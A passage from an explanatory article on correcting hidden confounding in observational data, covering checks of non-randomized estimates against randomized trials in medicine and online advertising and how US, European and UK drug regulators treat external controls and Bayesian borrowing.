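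The result depends on assumptions that no one can confirm from the log. If warned users are better than others at extracting harmful answers from the same kind of request, warnings are related to the outcome even among requests of that kind, and the method fails. The flag also fails as a proxy if the router used an unrecorded version of it to choose the model. The proxies must also carry enough information about the hidden cause. If that cause had three levels, each proxy would need at least three values. If warnings barely predicted risky requests, the two equations would be nearly the same and chance errors would dominate the solution.

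For sequences of decisions, *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses one set of bridge functions in place of the usual weights and another in place of the outcome model. The analyst needs suitable proxies at every step, and which proxies are suitable depends partly on the policy being evaluated. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines logs from several settings to choose a policy for a new setting, so one log can supply information that another lacks. The analyst has to specify which causal relationships stay the same across the settings.

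### Correcting the log with a small experiment

A company can also randomize a small part of its traffic. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) uses such a sample to measure the bias in a large confounded dataset. For cases with recorded characteristics x, let ω(x) be the new version's apparent effect in the log and τ(x) its true effect. The difference η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x) is the hidden confounding.

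The analyst first estimates ω from the log. In the experiment, let p be the probability of receiving the new version. Multiplying each outcome Y by q, which is 1/p for the new version and −1/(1 − p) for the old, gives a very noisy but unbiased measure of the effect for that case. The analyst then finds the coefficients θ that minimize

Σ (qY − ω(x) − θᵀx)²

over the experimental cases, and estimates the effect anywhere in the log as ω(x) + θᵀx.

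This method does not require full knowledge of the confounders, but it assumes that the bias has a simple form, here a linear function of the recorded characteristics. The experiment does not have to cover every kind of case in the log, because the analyst extends the correction to the rest, but this extension is the main risk. For example, if users intent on misuse avoided the new model in English but not in other languages, a correction measured only on English conversations would bias the estimates for the other languages. The method also assumes that taking part in the experiment does not change the outcome.

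In the two-model example, suppose the company randomly assigns 100,000 requests to each model. Each would give about 69 harmful answers, and the difference between their rates would have a standard error of about 1.2 per 10,000. This is precise enough to show that the log's apparent improvement of 7.92 per 10,000 is false. If the analyst applies a single correction to all cases, the corrected average for the experiment's traffic is the experiment's result. The log adds information only about how the effect varies between kinds of case and about traffic the experiment did not cover.

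Jin and Syrgkanis prove that replay and a small randomized experiment are together enough to estimate each model's average outcome. Replay supplies the answers each model would give, and the experiment shows how users respond to answers of that kind when they don't choose the model themselves. The confounded log is not necessary, though it can reduce chance error. The proof assumes that the experiment includes the kinds of answer that replay produces and that the experiment's requests represent the intended traffic. It covers only single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's hidden traits influence later messages and, through them, the model's later answers.

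One test compared several ways of using the log on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models, with simulated user choices and simulated experiments. The task was to recommend the best model for each article, and the loss was the average drop in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, from recommending a worse one. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomized ones, the best method that used the log had a loss of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment alone had a loss of 0.0121, slightly lower than any method that used the log, and it still had the lowest loss when there was ten times as much logged data.

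## Checks of non-randomized estimates against randomized results

Researchers have sometimes estimated the same effect with and without randomization. The gap between the two results reflects hidden bias in the non-randomized estimate, chance, and any differences in what the two studies measured. Medical researchers have made such comparisons since the 1970s, and researchers at online platforms have more recently made them with records of millions of users.

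### The same treatment at different times

The simplest check compares groups of patients who received the same treatment at different times. Pocock did this in 1977 with 19 pairs of groups. According to Testing Treatments, a guide to medical research for general readers, the patients had advanced lung cancer and the two groups in each pair were not detectably different. Yet the change in annual death rate between the two groups ranged from 24% better to 46% worse. If the later patients had also taken a useless drug, a historical comparison would have made the drug appear responsible for these changes.

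Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) made a similar check for childhood cancer in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*. Before a randomized trial begins, its investigators use past results to predict how the control group will fare, so that they can calculate how many patients they need. Moroz and colleagues reasoned that, without randomization, the same past results would have served as the historical control, so they compared the predictions with the actual outcomes of 47 control groups.

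Of the 47 control groups, 34 did better than predicted and 12 did worse. On average they did 3.8 percentage points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 7.0. The differences ranged from 23 points worse to 34 points better, and 18 groups differed from the prediction by at least 10 points. In a control group of about 110 patients, a typical size for these trials, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time.

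Historical controls would therefore have made the new treatments look better. The median advantage of a new treatment was 2.0 points over the randomized controls and 6.5 points over the predicted outcome. In the 11 comparisons designed to show equivalence or non-inferiority, the median was 1.0 point worse than the randomized controls but 0.9 points better than the predicted outcome. The predictions are an imperfect substitute for real historical controls, since investigators may round them or choose them cautiously. An analyst with individual patient records could also have adjusted for age and stage of disease.

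### Historical and randomized trials of the same therapy

In 1982 Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith compared 56 historically controlled trials with 50 randomized trials of the same six therapies, which included coronary artery surgery and anticoagulants after a heart attack. Each trial's own investigators judged the therapy effective in 79% of the historically controlled trials and 20% of the randomized ones. Treated patients fared about equally well under both designs. The difference came mainly from the control patients, who did worse in the historically controlled trials. Adjusting for recorded prognostic factors did not remove this difference.

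The percentages somewhat overstate the bias, because a small randomized trial can miss a real benefit and a small historical study with a disappointing result may never be published. Neither problem explains why the historical controls had poorer outcomes.

Later reviews were more favorable to non-randomized research. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* contrasts the 1982 result with a review by John Concato and colleagues of 99 studies on five clinical topics. That review found that observational and randomized studies gave "remarkably similar" results on average. The observational studies were cohort and case-control studies, which usually draw both groups of patients from the same period, so improvements in care over time affect them less than they affect comparisons with historical controls.

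Individual studies can also have large errors even when observational and randomized estimates agree closely on average. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 reviews of drug research. The median ratio of the observational to the randomized estimate was 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement. But 43.2% of the comparisons showed an extreme difference, and in 17.6% the two estimates differed significantly and were in opposite directions.

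### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

In the 1980s and 1990s, doctors gave tens of thousands of women with breast cancer chemotherapy at doses high enough to destroy their bone marrow, then restored the marrow with cells collected from them beforehand. The early evidence for this treatment came largely from historical comparisons. In 1993 William Peters and colleagues reported on 85 women whose cancer had spread to at least ten lymph nodes. About 72% were alive without a relapse after two and a half years, compared with 38% to 52% of similar patients in earlier trials of standard chemotherapy.

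Peters also led a randomized trial that compared the high dose with an intermediate dose of the same drugs in 785 women with the same kind of disease. After five years, 61% of the high-dose group and 58% of the intermediate-dose group were free of relapse, a difference that chance could explain. Overall survival was 71% in both groups, and 33 women died from the high-dose treatment. In a later pooled analysis of 15 trials, the treatment delayed relapse but did not significantly improve survival.

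The early results were misleading partly because of how patients were selected. Women had to be fairly young and fit to qualify for a transplant, and extensive scans excluded those with hidden spread. A 1997 study measured the effect of such selection in 1,581 women with metastatic breast cancer who had all received ordinary chemotherapy. Those who would have qualified for a transplant survived a median of about 30 months, compared with 17 months for the others. If transplant patients had been compared with all past patients, this difference would have looked like an effect of the transplant.

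### Trials emulated with insurance claims

Older comparisons usually matched a trial with existing observational studies, which often differed from it in patients, doses or outcomes. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project at Harvard Medical School, instead designed each observational study to copy a particular trial, a method called target trial emulation. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results for 32 drug trials.

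The team used three US databases of insurance claims. For each trial, it applied the trial's entry criteria to the insured patients and identified those starting one of the two drugs. It used propensity scores to match the two groups on more than 100 characteristics recorded before treatment. The team registered each protocol before comparing outcomes. It chose trials that claims data could plausibly reproduce, where the data recorded the key confounders and included enough patients. The results therefore show how well the method works under favorable conditions.

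The results are mostly hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.80 means that the outcome, such as a heart attack, occurred at a 20% lower rate with the first drug than with the second. The correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82, and 66% of the database estimates fell inside the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. Removing one or two outlying trials changed the correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86.

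Adjustment worked well in some cases and poorly in others, even with the same databases and methods:

| Trial | Database, before matching | Database, after matching | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPA-REG (diabetes) | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| ONTARGET (blood pressure) | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
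| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

Matching removed nearly all of the bias in EMPA-REG but only about half in SAVOR-TIMI, where the database study found a clear benefit from a drug that had no effect on the outcome in the trial. The trial had compared the drug with a placebo. Claims data have no placebo group, so the team used patients starting a much cheaper, older type of drug, whom it expected to differ in income and other social factors that claims record poorly. Two other diabetes trials, TECOS and CARMELINA, had the same problem, and in both the database study found a significant benefit that the trial did not.

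The project's measures of agreement did not detect this pattern. TECOS and CARMELINA met all three because the trials' confidence intervals were wide enough to include the biased database estimates. A non-randomized estimate can therefore agree with a trial by the usual standards and still lead to a different conclusion.

The team also tested negative controls and similar outcomes for which earlier research had established the expected result. Of 35 such outcomes, 83% came out as expected, but passing this check did not reliably identify the accurate emulations. Five of the six unexpected results came from emulations that agreed well with their trials, and four of the five emulations that differed most from their trials had passed.

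### Why close emulations agreed better

Wang and Schneeweiss divided the trials into 16 whose design could be closely emulated with claims data and 16 whose design could not. The correlation between the trial results and the claims-based estimates was 0.93 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. They made this division after running the emulations, so it may partly reflect hindsight.

The IMPACT trial, for example, tested inhalers in patients with chronic lung disease, many of whom had to stop their usual medication when they entered. Stopping it can make the disease worse for a while, so the trial partly measured the effect of withdrawing treatment. Patients in routine care did not have to make this change, so the database study measured a somewhat different effect. Recording more about the patients would not have removed this difference.

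Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, examined 29 of the pairs. They measured how far the differences between trial and database results exceeded chance, on a scale where 1 means no excess. The value was 1.90 overall, but it fell to 1.003 after they allowed for three features of the trials:

- Treatment began in the hospital. Claims do not record drugs given there, so the database study could begin only after discharge and missed early effects and early deaths.
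- Patients had to stop an existing treatment at randomization, as in IMPACT.
- The drug took a long time to work. Patients in routine care often stop taking a drug sooner than trial participants do, so many never reached the period of benefit.

This suggests that hidden confounding was a smaller problem than mismatched questions, at least in trials chosen because their confounders were well recorded. However, Heyard and colleagues chose the three features by searching 1,024 possible combinations using only 29 pairs, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

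A larger review supports part of their explanation. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between paired results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close emulations. Agreement was worse for drugs with delayed effects, but stopping an earlier treatment made no measurable difference. The review's final model of design features explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement.

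The review also describes how poor study design alone can mislead. When researchers used a Swedish registry to emulate IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis, they found almost no difference in mortality, as the trial had. Traditional analyses of the same question reversed the result because they introduced immortal time bias, which arises when patients must survive for some time before they count as treated. For example, if follow-up begins at diagnosis but treatment begins six months later, patients who die in those six months are never counted as treated, so the treatment appears to prolong life.

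In nearly all the emulations, the investigators also had the advantage of already knowing the trial's result. Only 35% of the 49 studies had a public protocol, and investigators may be less likely to publish an emulation that fails. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier review by Lars Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Those observational studies overestimated the reduction in mortality by about 31% on average.

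RCT-DUPLICATE predicted the results of two trials before those results were public, and both predictions met the project's measures of agreement. For CAROLINA, a diabetes trial, the database study gave a hazard ratio of 0.91 and the trial gave 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, a prostate cancer trial, the database study gave 1.35 and the trial gave 1.28, but the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

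### Cancer registries and health records

Cancer registry data matched trial results much less closely than insurance claims did. In *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the survival results of 141 randomized trials using the National Cancer Database, a large US registry. They adjusted for age, income, other illnesses, tumor stage and other recorded characteristics. The correlation between the registry estimates and the trials' hazard ratios was 0.17 before adjustment and 0.26 after.

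About 70% of the adjusted estimates fell inside the trial's confidence interval, but the median trial had only 396 patients, so the intervals were often wide enough to include a poor estimate. The registry analyses were much larger, with a median of 6,543 patients. Of the 92 trials that found no significant survival difference, 57 had an adjusted registry analysis that did find one. Some of these may be real differences that the trials were too small to detect, but the low correlation suggests that many are biases that reached statistical significance because the registry samples were so large.

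The registry does not record how well patients could carry out daily activities, which influences both a doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's survival. It also lacks laboratory results and drug names. Kumar and colleagues counted survival from diagnosis, which exposes comparisons with longer treatments to immortal time bias. They looked for features, such as the type of cancer or treatment, that would identify the more reliable comparisons, and found none.

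Electronic health records can contain more of this information. In 2020 Gillis Carrigan and colleagues used such records to rebuild the control groups of completed trials in advanced lung cancer. They then compared the patients given each trial's experimental treatment with the rebuilt group instead of the original controls. In most of the eleven comparisons, the hazard ratio for death was similar to the one from the randomized trial. Because the result covers one cancer with a short course and a clear outcome, it does not establish that health records can replace the controls in other diseases.

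### Facebook's advertising experiments

Online platforms can run many large experiments and keep detailed user records, so they offer a demanding test of statistical adjustment. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analyzed 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook, with 1,673 measured outcomes. The median experiment included about 7.4 million users.

In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, whose members could see the ad, and a control group, whose members could not. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw it. Comparing the two groups gave the randomized estimate of the ad's effect on the people who saw it.

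Gordon and colleagues then set the control group aside, as if the advertiser had never run an experiment. They compared the test-group users who saw the ad with those who did not and adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features. These included age, interests, recent online activity, past purchases and Facebook's prediction of whether the user would respond to the ad. One method grouped users with similar propensity scores. The other, double machine learning, combines a propensity model with an outcome model, much like the doubly robust estimates described earlier. Both methods used large neural networks.

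The table shows the median lift across the experiments. Lift is the percentage increase in the outcome among people who saw the ad. For example, if 100 of these people would have bought a product without the ad and 105 did buy it, the lift is 5%.

| Type of outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
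| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as making a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases and other late outcomes, the typical error of double machine learning was 57 percentage points, more than ten times the median true lift. When the experiment found a significant effect, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in 75% of cases. Double machine learning was still better than a simple comparison, removing at least half of the bias for more than half of the outcomes, but it made the error larger for about a fifth.

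The experiments are an imperfect benchmark. A quarter of them were too small to measure a 10% lift reliably, so chance in the experimental results explains some of the disagreement, especially for ads with little effect. All the advertisers had also chosen to run a large experiment, and other advertisers may differ. Neither problem could plausibly explain why the adjusted estimates were so much higher overall.

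The bias came from how Facebook chose who saw the ad, not from differences in timing, since all the users belonged to the same audience during the same campaign. People who spend more time online are more likely both to see an ad and to buy something. Facebook also runs an auction for each ad space, and the result depends partly on the predicted chance that the user will respond. This prediction changes constantly, and Facebook does not keep all the information behind each auction. So although the 5,000 features described the users well, they did not fully describe how Facebook decided to show them the ad.

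Gordon and colleagues conclude that the problem lies more in the data than in the models. They cite a 2021 study by Srinivas Tunuguntla as a sign that better data could help. Tunuguntla built a system for buying ads and recorded the details of each bid, and an estimate from these records closely matched the result of a randomized experiment. One success on a purpose-built system is limited evidence. Gordon and colleagues also expect that keeping such records would be too expensive for a large platform to justify.

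The adjusted estimates were more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also more accurate when fewer people would have bought the product anyway and when less of the audience saw the ad. The average error remained high even in these cases.

### Recommenders and language models

In 2014 Florent Garcin and colleagues tested several recommendation methods for the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch, both on old records of what people had read and in a live test. Recommending the most popular stories did best on the old records but worst in the live test. A likely reason is that readers find popular stories without help, so a method can predict those visits accurately while adding little.

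Estimates based on randomized recommendations were much more accurate. In 2011 Lihong Li and colleagues used data from Yahoo's front page, where some visitors had seen a randomly chosen story. To evaluate a new algorithm, they kept only the visits in which it would have chosen the story the visitor saw. Because the stories had been chosen at random, these visits were a fair sample of how visitors would respond to the algorithm's recommendations. The estimated click rates closely matched those from live use. The method's main drawback is that it discards much of the data, about 95% of visits when there are 20 stories to choose from.

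Athey and colleagues' proposed method for chatbot logs relies on similar randomness in a model's answers. It requires a second answer, which roughly doubles the cost of using the model, but the provider can generate that answer later and only for a sample of conversations. If the provider does not reveal the probabilities of the model's answers, the analyst can estimate them by sampling several more answers to the same question. A direct test would use the method to predict the effect of a change, such as friendlier answers, and compare the prediction with the result of an experiment that randomly instructs the model to be friendlier.

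Other evaluations of language models provide weaker evidence on this point. Jin and Syrgkanis's comparison of article summaries, described earlier, had known correct answers, but the users' choices and the experiments were both simulated. A company can also compare a replay forecast with the rate of harmful answers after release. This tests the forecast under real conditions, but changes in traffic since the forecast can hide an error or create one.

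### The AI Clinician

In medicine, an offline estimate can attract wide attention before anyone has checked it against a randomized result. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Every four hours it chooses one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They developed it using the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions and tested it on those of about 79,000 others.

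Off-policy evaluation suggested that the system's choices would lead to better survival than the doctors' choices. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system recommended. Neither comparison was randomized, so those patients may have been easier to treat, and doctors may have responded to signs of illness that were not in the records.

Omer Gottesman and colleagues also criticized evaluations of this kind because few patients receive the whole sequence of treatments being evaluated. If doctors chose the recommended combination 30% of the time, independently at each step, they would follow ten recommendations in a row for only about 6 patients in a million, or fewer than one among 79,000. Real decisions are less independent, but the estimate can still depend on a few patients with very large weights. Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the system's recommendations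 for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best treatment.

In 2022 Paul Festor and colleagues, including members of the original team, tested the system in four hazardous situations that clinical experts had defined. It recommended fewer hazardous treatments than doctors had given in three of them, and the difference in the fourth was not significant. This test also used past records, so it could test whether the system avoided recognized mistakes but not whether patients would live longer.

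The AI Clinician tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and two large randomized trials have since tested a simpler form of this approach. In CLASSIC, a trial of 1,554 patients, 42.3% of those on restricted fluids died within 90 days, compared with 42.1% of those on standard treatment. CLOVERS assigned 1,563 patients to either less fluid with earlier vasopressors or more fluid, and mortality was 14.0% with less fluid and 14.9% with more. Neither trial tested the system itself, whose recommendations vary from patient to patient. But the results make it unlikely that a general shift toward less fluid would save many lives, so any large benefit would have to come from choosing the right patients for it.

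### From past errors to a new case

Past comparisons can show how large errors tend to be, but not the error in a new study. In RCT-DUPLICATE, the average difference between the trial and database results was close to zero, but the 95% range for individual pairs extended about 0.38 in either direction on the logarithmic scale. If a new database study gives a hazard ratio of 0.80, a trial of the same drug could plausibly find anything from 0.55, a large benefit, to 1.18, a moderate harm. Part of this range is due to chance in the trials.

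A similar calculation works for the childhood cancer results, where the differences that Moroz and colleagues found have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Removing the chance error expected in control groups of typical size leaves a standard deviation of about 10 points from drift. If new studies resemble these, the drift in the next one has a 95% range from about 16 points against the new treatment to 23 points in its favor. Subtracting the average bias of 3.8 points would center this range on zero but would not narrow it. By Pocock's formula, with a survival rate of 60%, even an unlimited number of historical patients would then count as only about 24 patients in the new trial.

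These calculations assume that the new study resembles those already checked. The RCT-DUPLICATE range comes from drug trials chosen because claims data recorded their main confounders, so it would be too optimistic for a cancer registry. Likewise, an average error for Facebook ads is a poor guide to the error for a chatbot whose users choose it for other reasons.

In both medicine and online platforms, adjustment usually reduces bias but often leaves much of it, and a larger dataset does not remove the rest. The number of recorded characteristics is also a poor guide to accuracy. RCT-DUPLICATE matched patients on about 100 characteristics and often came close to the trial results, while Gordon and colleagues used 5,000 and usually got estimates far from the experimental results.

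The difference is probably due to how people were selected for treatment. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs may have little reason to prefer one for a particular patient, so the choice is only weakly related to how the patient will fare. Facebook selects users partly because it expects them to respond, so exposure is closely related to the outcome. Ads also have small effects, so even a modest remaining bias can be larger than the effect. The accurate results from Yahoo and from Tunuguntla's bidding system came from platforms where the analyst knew how the choices had been made.

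## What drug regulators have accepted and refused

Regulators usually have to judge an external control before anyone can check it against a randomized result. US, European and British regulators all prefer randomized trials, but each allows external controls in some cases where randomization is not feasible.

### US law and the international standard

Before the FDA can approve a drug, US law generally requires substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. FDA regulations recognize several kinds of control. Most are concurrent, such as a placebo, another dose or another drug, but the regulations also recognize historical controls. They usually reserve these for special circumstances, because investigators can seldom assess past patients as thoroughly as current ones. Examples include diseases with high and predictable mortality and drugs whose effect is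 self-evident, such as general anesthetics.

ICH E10, the 2001 international guidance on control groups, identifies the inability to control bias as the main weakness of external controls. It says they should be used only when the treatment has a dramatic effect, the disease follows a highly predictable course and the outcome is objective. It also calls for much larger effects and much stronger statistical significance than a randomized trial would need. Requiring a larger effect protects better against bias than requiring stronger significance, because in a large enough registry even a small bias can produce a highly significant result.

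### The FDA's 2023 draft on external controls

The FDA's 2023 draft guidance covers trials whose control group is entirely external. It is not binding, but sponsors can use it to anticipate what reviewers will ask. The FDA states that unmeasured confounding "cannot be eliminated" in such trials, so it asks sponsors to plan before the trial how they will assess the likely size of the bias and its effect on the result. It also warns that more complex statistical methods usually need more assumptions, which often can't be verified.

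For this reason the FDA finds external controls more convincing when the expected effect is large. Suppose hidden differences between the groups could change survival by up to 10 percentage points. If survival is 70% with the drug and 20% in the registry, those differences could explain at most 10 of the 50 points. If the figures are 68% and 60%, hidden differences could explain the whole 8-point gap. The FDA advises that an externally controlled trial may be unsuitable when sponsors expect only a modest effect. It adds that in many situations sponsors should choose another design "regardless of the prevalence of disease", so a disease's rarity alone does not justify an external control.

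In the draft, the FDA also asks sponsors to choose the external control and the analysis method before the trial begins. A sponsor who already has the single-arm results could otherwise look for a control group that did badly, and the simulations by Chiam and colleagues showed how much such selection can inflate error rates. The external outcomes often exist already, so the FDA wants sponsors to make design decisions without seeing them. It recommends that sponsors list every data source they consulted, justify each exclusion and keep an audit trail of who accessed the data and what analyses they ran. Sponsors must also give the agency the individual patient records for both groups, so a company that doesn't own the control data needs a contract that guarantees this access.

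Finally, the FDA says in a footnote that it does not recommend non-inferiority claims with an external control. To see why, suppose that, in comparable patients, an old antibiotic cures 80% and a new one cures 70%. To claim non-inferiority, the company must show that the new drug is less than 5 points worse. It compares 1,800 patients on the new drug with records of 1,800 past patients on the old one. The past patients were sicker, and only 71% were cured. The new drug therefore appears 1 point worse, with a confidence interval from about 4 points worse to 2 points better. Even the low end of that interval is within the 5-point margin, so the claim succeeds although the drug is 10 points worse.

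A non-inferiority margin is small, so a bias of a few points can hide a real loss. Sponsors also cannot rely on a large expected effect to outweigh the bias, because they are trying to show the difference is small. The advice applies to purely external controls. The agency's later draft mentions a proposed non-inferiority trial in children with multiple sclerosis that would have added past results for the older drug to a randomized control group.

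### The FDA's 2026 draft on Bayesian methods

In January 2026 the agency turned to borrowing in the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also a draft. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the probability the sponsor must reach. Sponsors can choose c so that the type I error rate stays at 2.5%. The FDA considers this suitable when the prior contains little information, or when the Bayesian method only helps to run a complex adaptive trial.

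It accepts that this calibration may not suit a trial that borrows. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues showed that strict control of the error rate generally removes the gain from borrowing. The sponsor and the agency can instead agree to interpret the posterior probability directly. If the probability that the drug works is 98%, they decide whether a 2% risk that it does not work is acceptable for the disease. This is reasonable only if the prior reflects all the relevant evidence, including unfavorable evidence.

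For these trials the FDA suggests other measures of reliability, such as the probability that a positive conclusion is correct. In the earlier example, suppose half of the drugs tested are useless and half raise the health score by 0.4. Without borrowing, about 3% of the drugs that pass are useless. If the analyst fully pools 100 registry patients who score 0.2 lower for an unrecorded reason, about 11% are. An analyst who assumed no drift would miss this problem, so the FDA asks sponsors to run the calculation under several plausible assumptions, including pessimistic ones.

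A sponsor who wants to borrow external data has to explain why the data are relevant and why a trial without them would be impractical. Relevance depends on how similar the patients, outcomes and care are, and on how recent the data are. The sponsor also has to show how strongly the prior influences the result and that the new trial will collect enough data of its own, including on safety. Sponsors have most often proposed borrowing for children's trials and rare diseases. For two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, reviewers accepted supporting analyses of children's trials that used adult results. The disease has similar underlying biology in children and adults, though it progresses differently in children.

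Sponsors must also simulate **prior-data conflict**, in which the new results differ notably from what the prior predicted. The simulations should cover every plausible degree of conflict, including a drug that has no effect in the new population. In an invented example, adult trials found an effect of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1, and a small children's trial will have a standard error of 0.2. If the adult result counts in full and success requires a 97.5% posterior probability that the drug works in children, the children's trial will succeed more than 99.9% of the time even if the drug does nothing for them.

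The sponsor could discount the adult result by raising its standard error to 0.4. A drug useless in children would then pass about 4.5% of the time, and a drug with an effect of 0.4 would pass about 62% of the time, compared with 52% without borrowing. The simulation shows the agency and the sponsor this trade-off before the trial begins, but they still have to decide whether it is worthwhile.

The FDA is less careful about mixture priors in the draft. It suggests that the weight on a component can be read as the probability that the external data apply, but Ratta and colleagues showed that reviewers also need to see the variance of the vague component.

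### Rebyota

The FDA cites Rebyota, which it approved in 2022, as an example of borrowing. Rebyota is made from donated stool and prevents repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea. Rebyota's phase 3 trial was randomized and placebo-controlled, and its main analysis borrowed data from an earlier placebo-controlled phase 2 trial.

In the phase 3 trial, 126 of 177 patients on Rebyota (71.2%) and 53 of 85 on placebo (62.4%) had no recurrence within eight weeks. The difference was 8.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 21. Without borrowing, the probability that Rebyota was better than placebo would have been about 92%, below the roughly 97.5% required.

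With borrowing, the model estimated success rates of 70.6% and 57.5%, according to the product's prescribing information. The difference was 13.1 points, with a 95% credible interval from 2.3 to 24.0, and the probability of superiority was 99.1%. The trial therefore succeeded only because of the borrowed data. The probability fell short of the stricter threshold of about 99.93% that the company had set for evidence comparable to two successful trials.

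Rebyota's sponsor borrowed from an earlier randomized trial. The FDA notes that borrowing a randomized comparison typically requires fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing controls alone. Suppose that 60% of untreated patients recover in a new trial, but only 45% did in an earlier one because its patients were frailer. If the drug has no effect, borrowing only the earlier controls, at equal weight, lowers the control rate to 52.5% and creates a false benefit of 7.5 points. If the analyst instead borrows the earlier trial's comparison between treated and untreated patients, that trial correctly contributes an effect of zero, because frailty lowered recovery equally in both groups.

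The analyst must still assume that the treatment works about equally well in both populations, which would be false if, for example, the drug helped frail patients less. The analyst must also compare each treated group with the controls from the same trial. Suppose the new trial has 180 treated patients and 90 controls, while the earlier one has 45 of each. Pooling the two trials gives recovery rates of 57% with the useless drug and 55% without it, because the frailer patients make up a larger share of the combined controls.

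In Rebyota's case, borrowing lowered the estimated success rate by about 5 percentage points for placebo but by less than 1 point for the treatment. The estimated benefit therefore rose because the placebo estimate fell more than the treatment estimate. The increase may be real, but it depends more on the similarity of the two trials than readers might expect of a randomized comparison.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

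The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does not yet have specific guidance on external controls. Its *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) schedules a draft for committee discussion in late 2026 and a final version by mid-2027. Hybrid trials will have separate guidance because the ability to randomize some patients makes them fundamentally different. Until the final version is published, sponsors can look to EMA's *Reflection paper on establishing efficacy based on single-arm trials*, according to which its main considerations may also apply when a trial includes a planned external control.

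EMA held a workshop on external controls in November 2025. According to its summary, which is not an official position, participants broadly agreed that external controls can support decisions but cannot replace randomized evidence. Several questioned whether p-values keep their usual meaning when the control group comes from outside the trial. Elina Asikanius, of the Finnish medicines agency, said that proposals often lack clarity, consistency and sound methods.

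The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published its final guideline on external controls drawn from routine health data on 8 December 2026. Many of its principles may also apply to controls from past trials. The MHRA prefers randomized trials where feasible and will consider external controls case by case, according to its guidance page (2021, updated 2026). EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Favors In-Trial Controls in Real-World Data Trials* (2026) reports that the agency favors keeping a comparison group inside the trial if a sponsor uses outside patients.

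The MHRA (2025) consultation draft bases this preference on the fact that randomized controls can expose bias in the external ones. If the two groups' results differ greatly, the sponsor will struggle to justify adding the external patients.

The MHRA's draft does not rule out external controls in any general scenario. But since unmeasured confounders may remain, the MHRA asks for results that are "very convincing", especially where a randomized trial would have been possible. A statistically significant difference may not be enough. The MHRA suggests repeating the comparison with two or more external sources, because agreement between them may ease concern about confounding, but this cannot reveal a bias that the sources share. For example, if trial participants are generally fitter than patients in routine care, comparing them with any registry of those patients will make the drug look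 better than it is.

### One approval and one refusal

The FDA accepted a purely external control when it approved sebelipase alfa, the enzyme treatment tested in nine babies, in 2015. Six of the nine babies lived past their first birthday, while all 21 untreated babies in the historical group had died by eight months of age. The disease was almost always fatal, the outcome was objective and the effect was very large.

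Hidden bias could hardly explain such a result. Even if the treated babies had been so much healthier than the historical ones that one in four would have survived the year without treatment, the chance of six or more of the nine surviving without it would have been only about 1%. The trial was too small to measure the benefit precisely, but it still showed that the drug worked.

In 2022, the FDA refused to approve omburtamab, a radioactive antibody for children whose neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue, had spread to the brain or its lining. Its developer, Y-mAbs Therapeutics, compared survival in a single-arm trial with survival among patients in a German childhood cancer registry. The children given omburtamab lived longer, but FDA reviewers concluded that they could not reliably attribute the difference to the drug. The two groups differed in important ways, including the other treatments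 they had received, and the application had no reliable data on tumor shrinkage to support the survival result. The agency's outside advisers voted 16 to 0 that the company had not shown a survival benefit.

Both diseases were rare and deadly, and both trials measured survival. But almost all untreated babies with the enzyme deficiency died within months, while survival among the neuroblastoma patients varied with their other treatment. The registry could not show how long the treated children would have lived without omburtamab.

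### AMT-130 and the Huntington's registry

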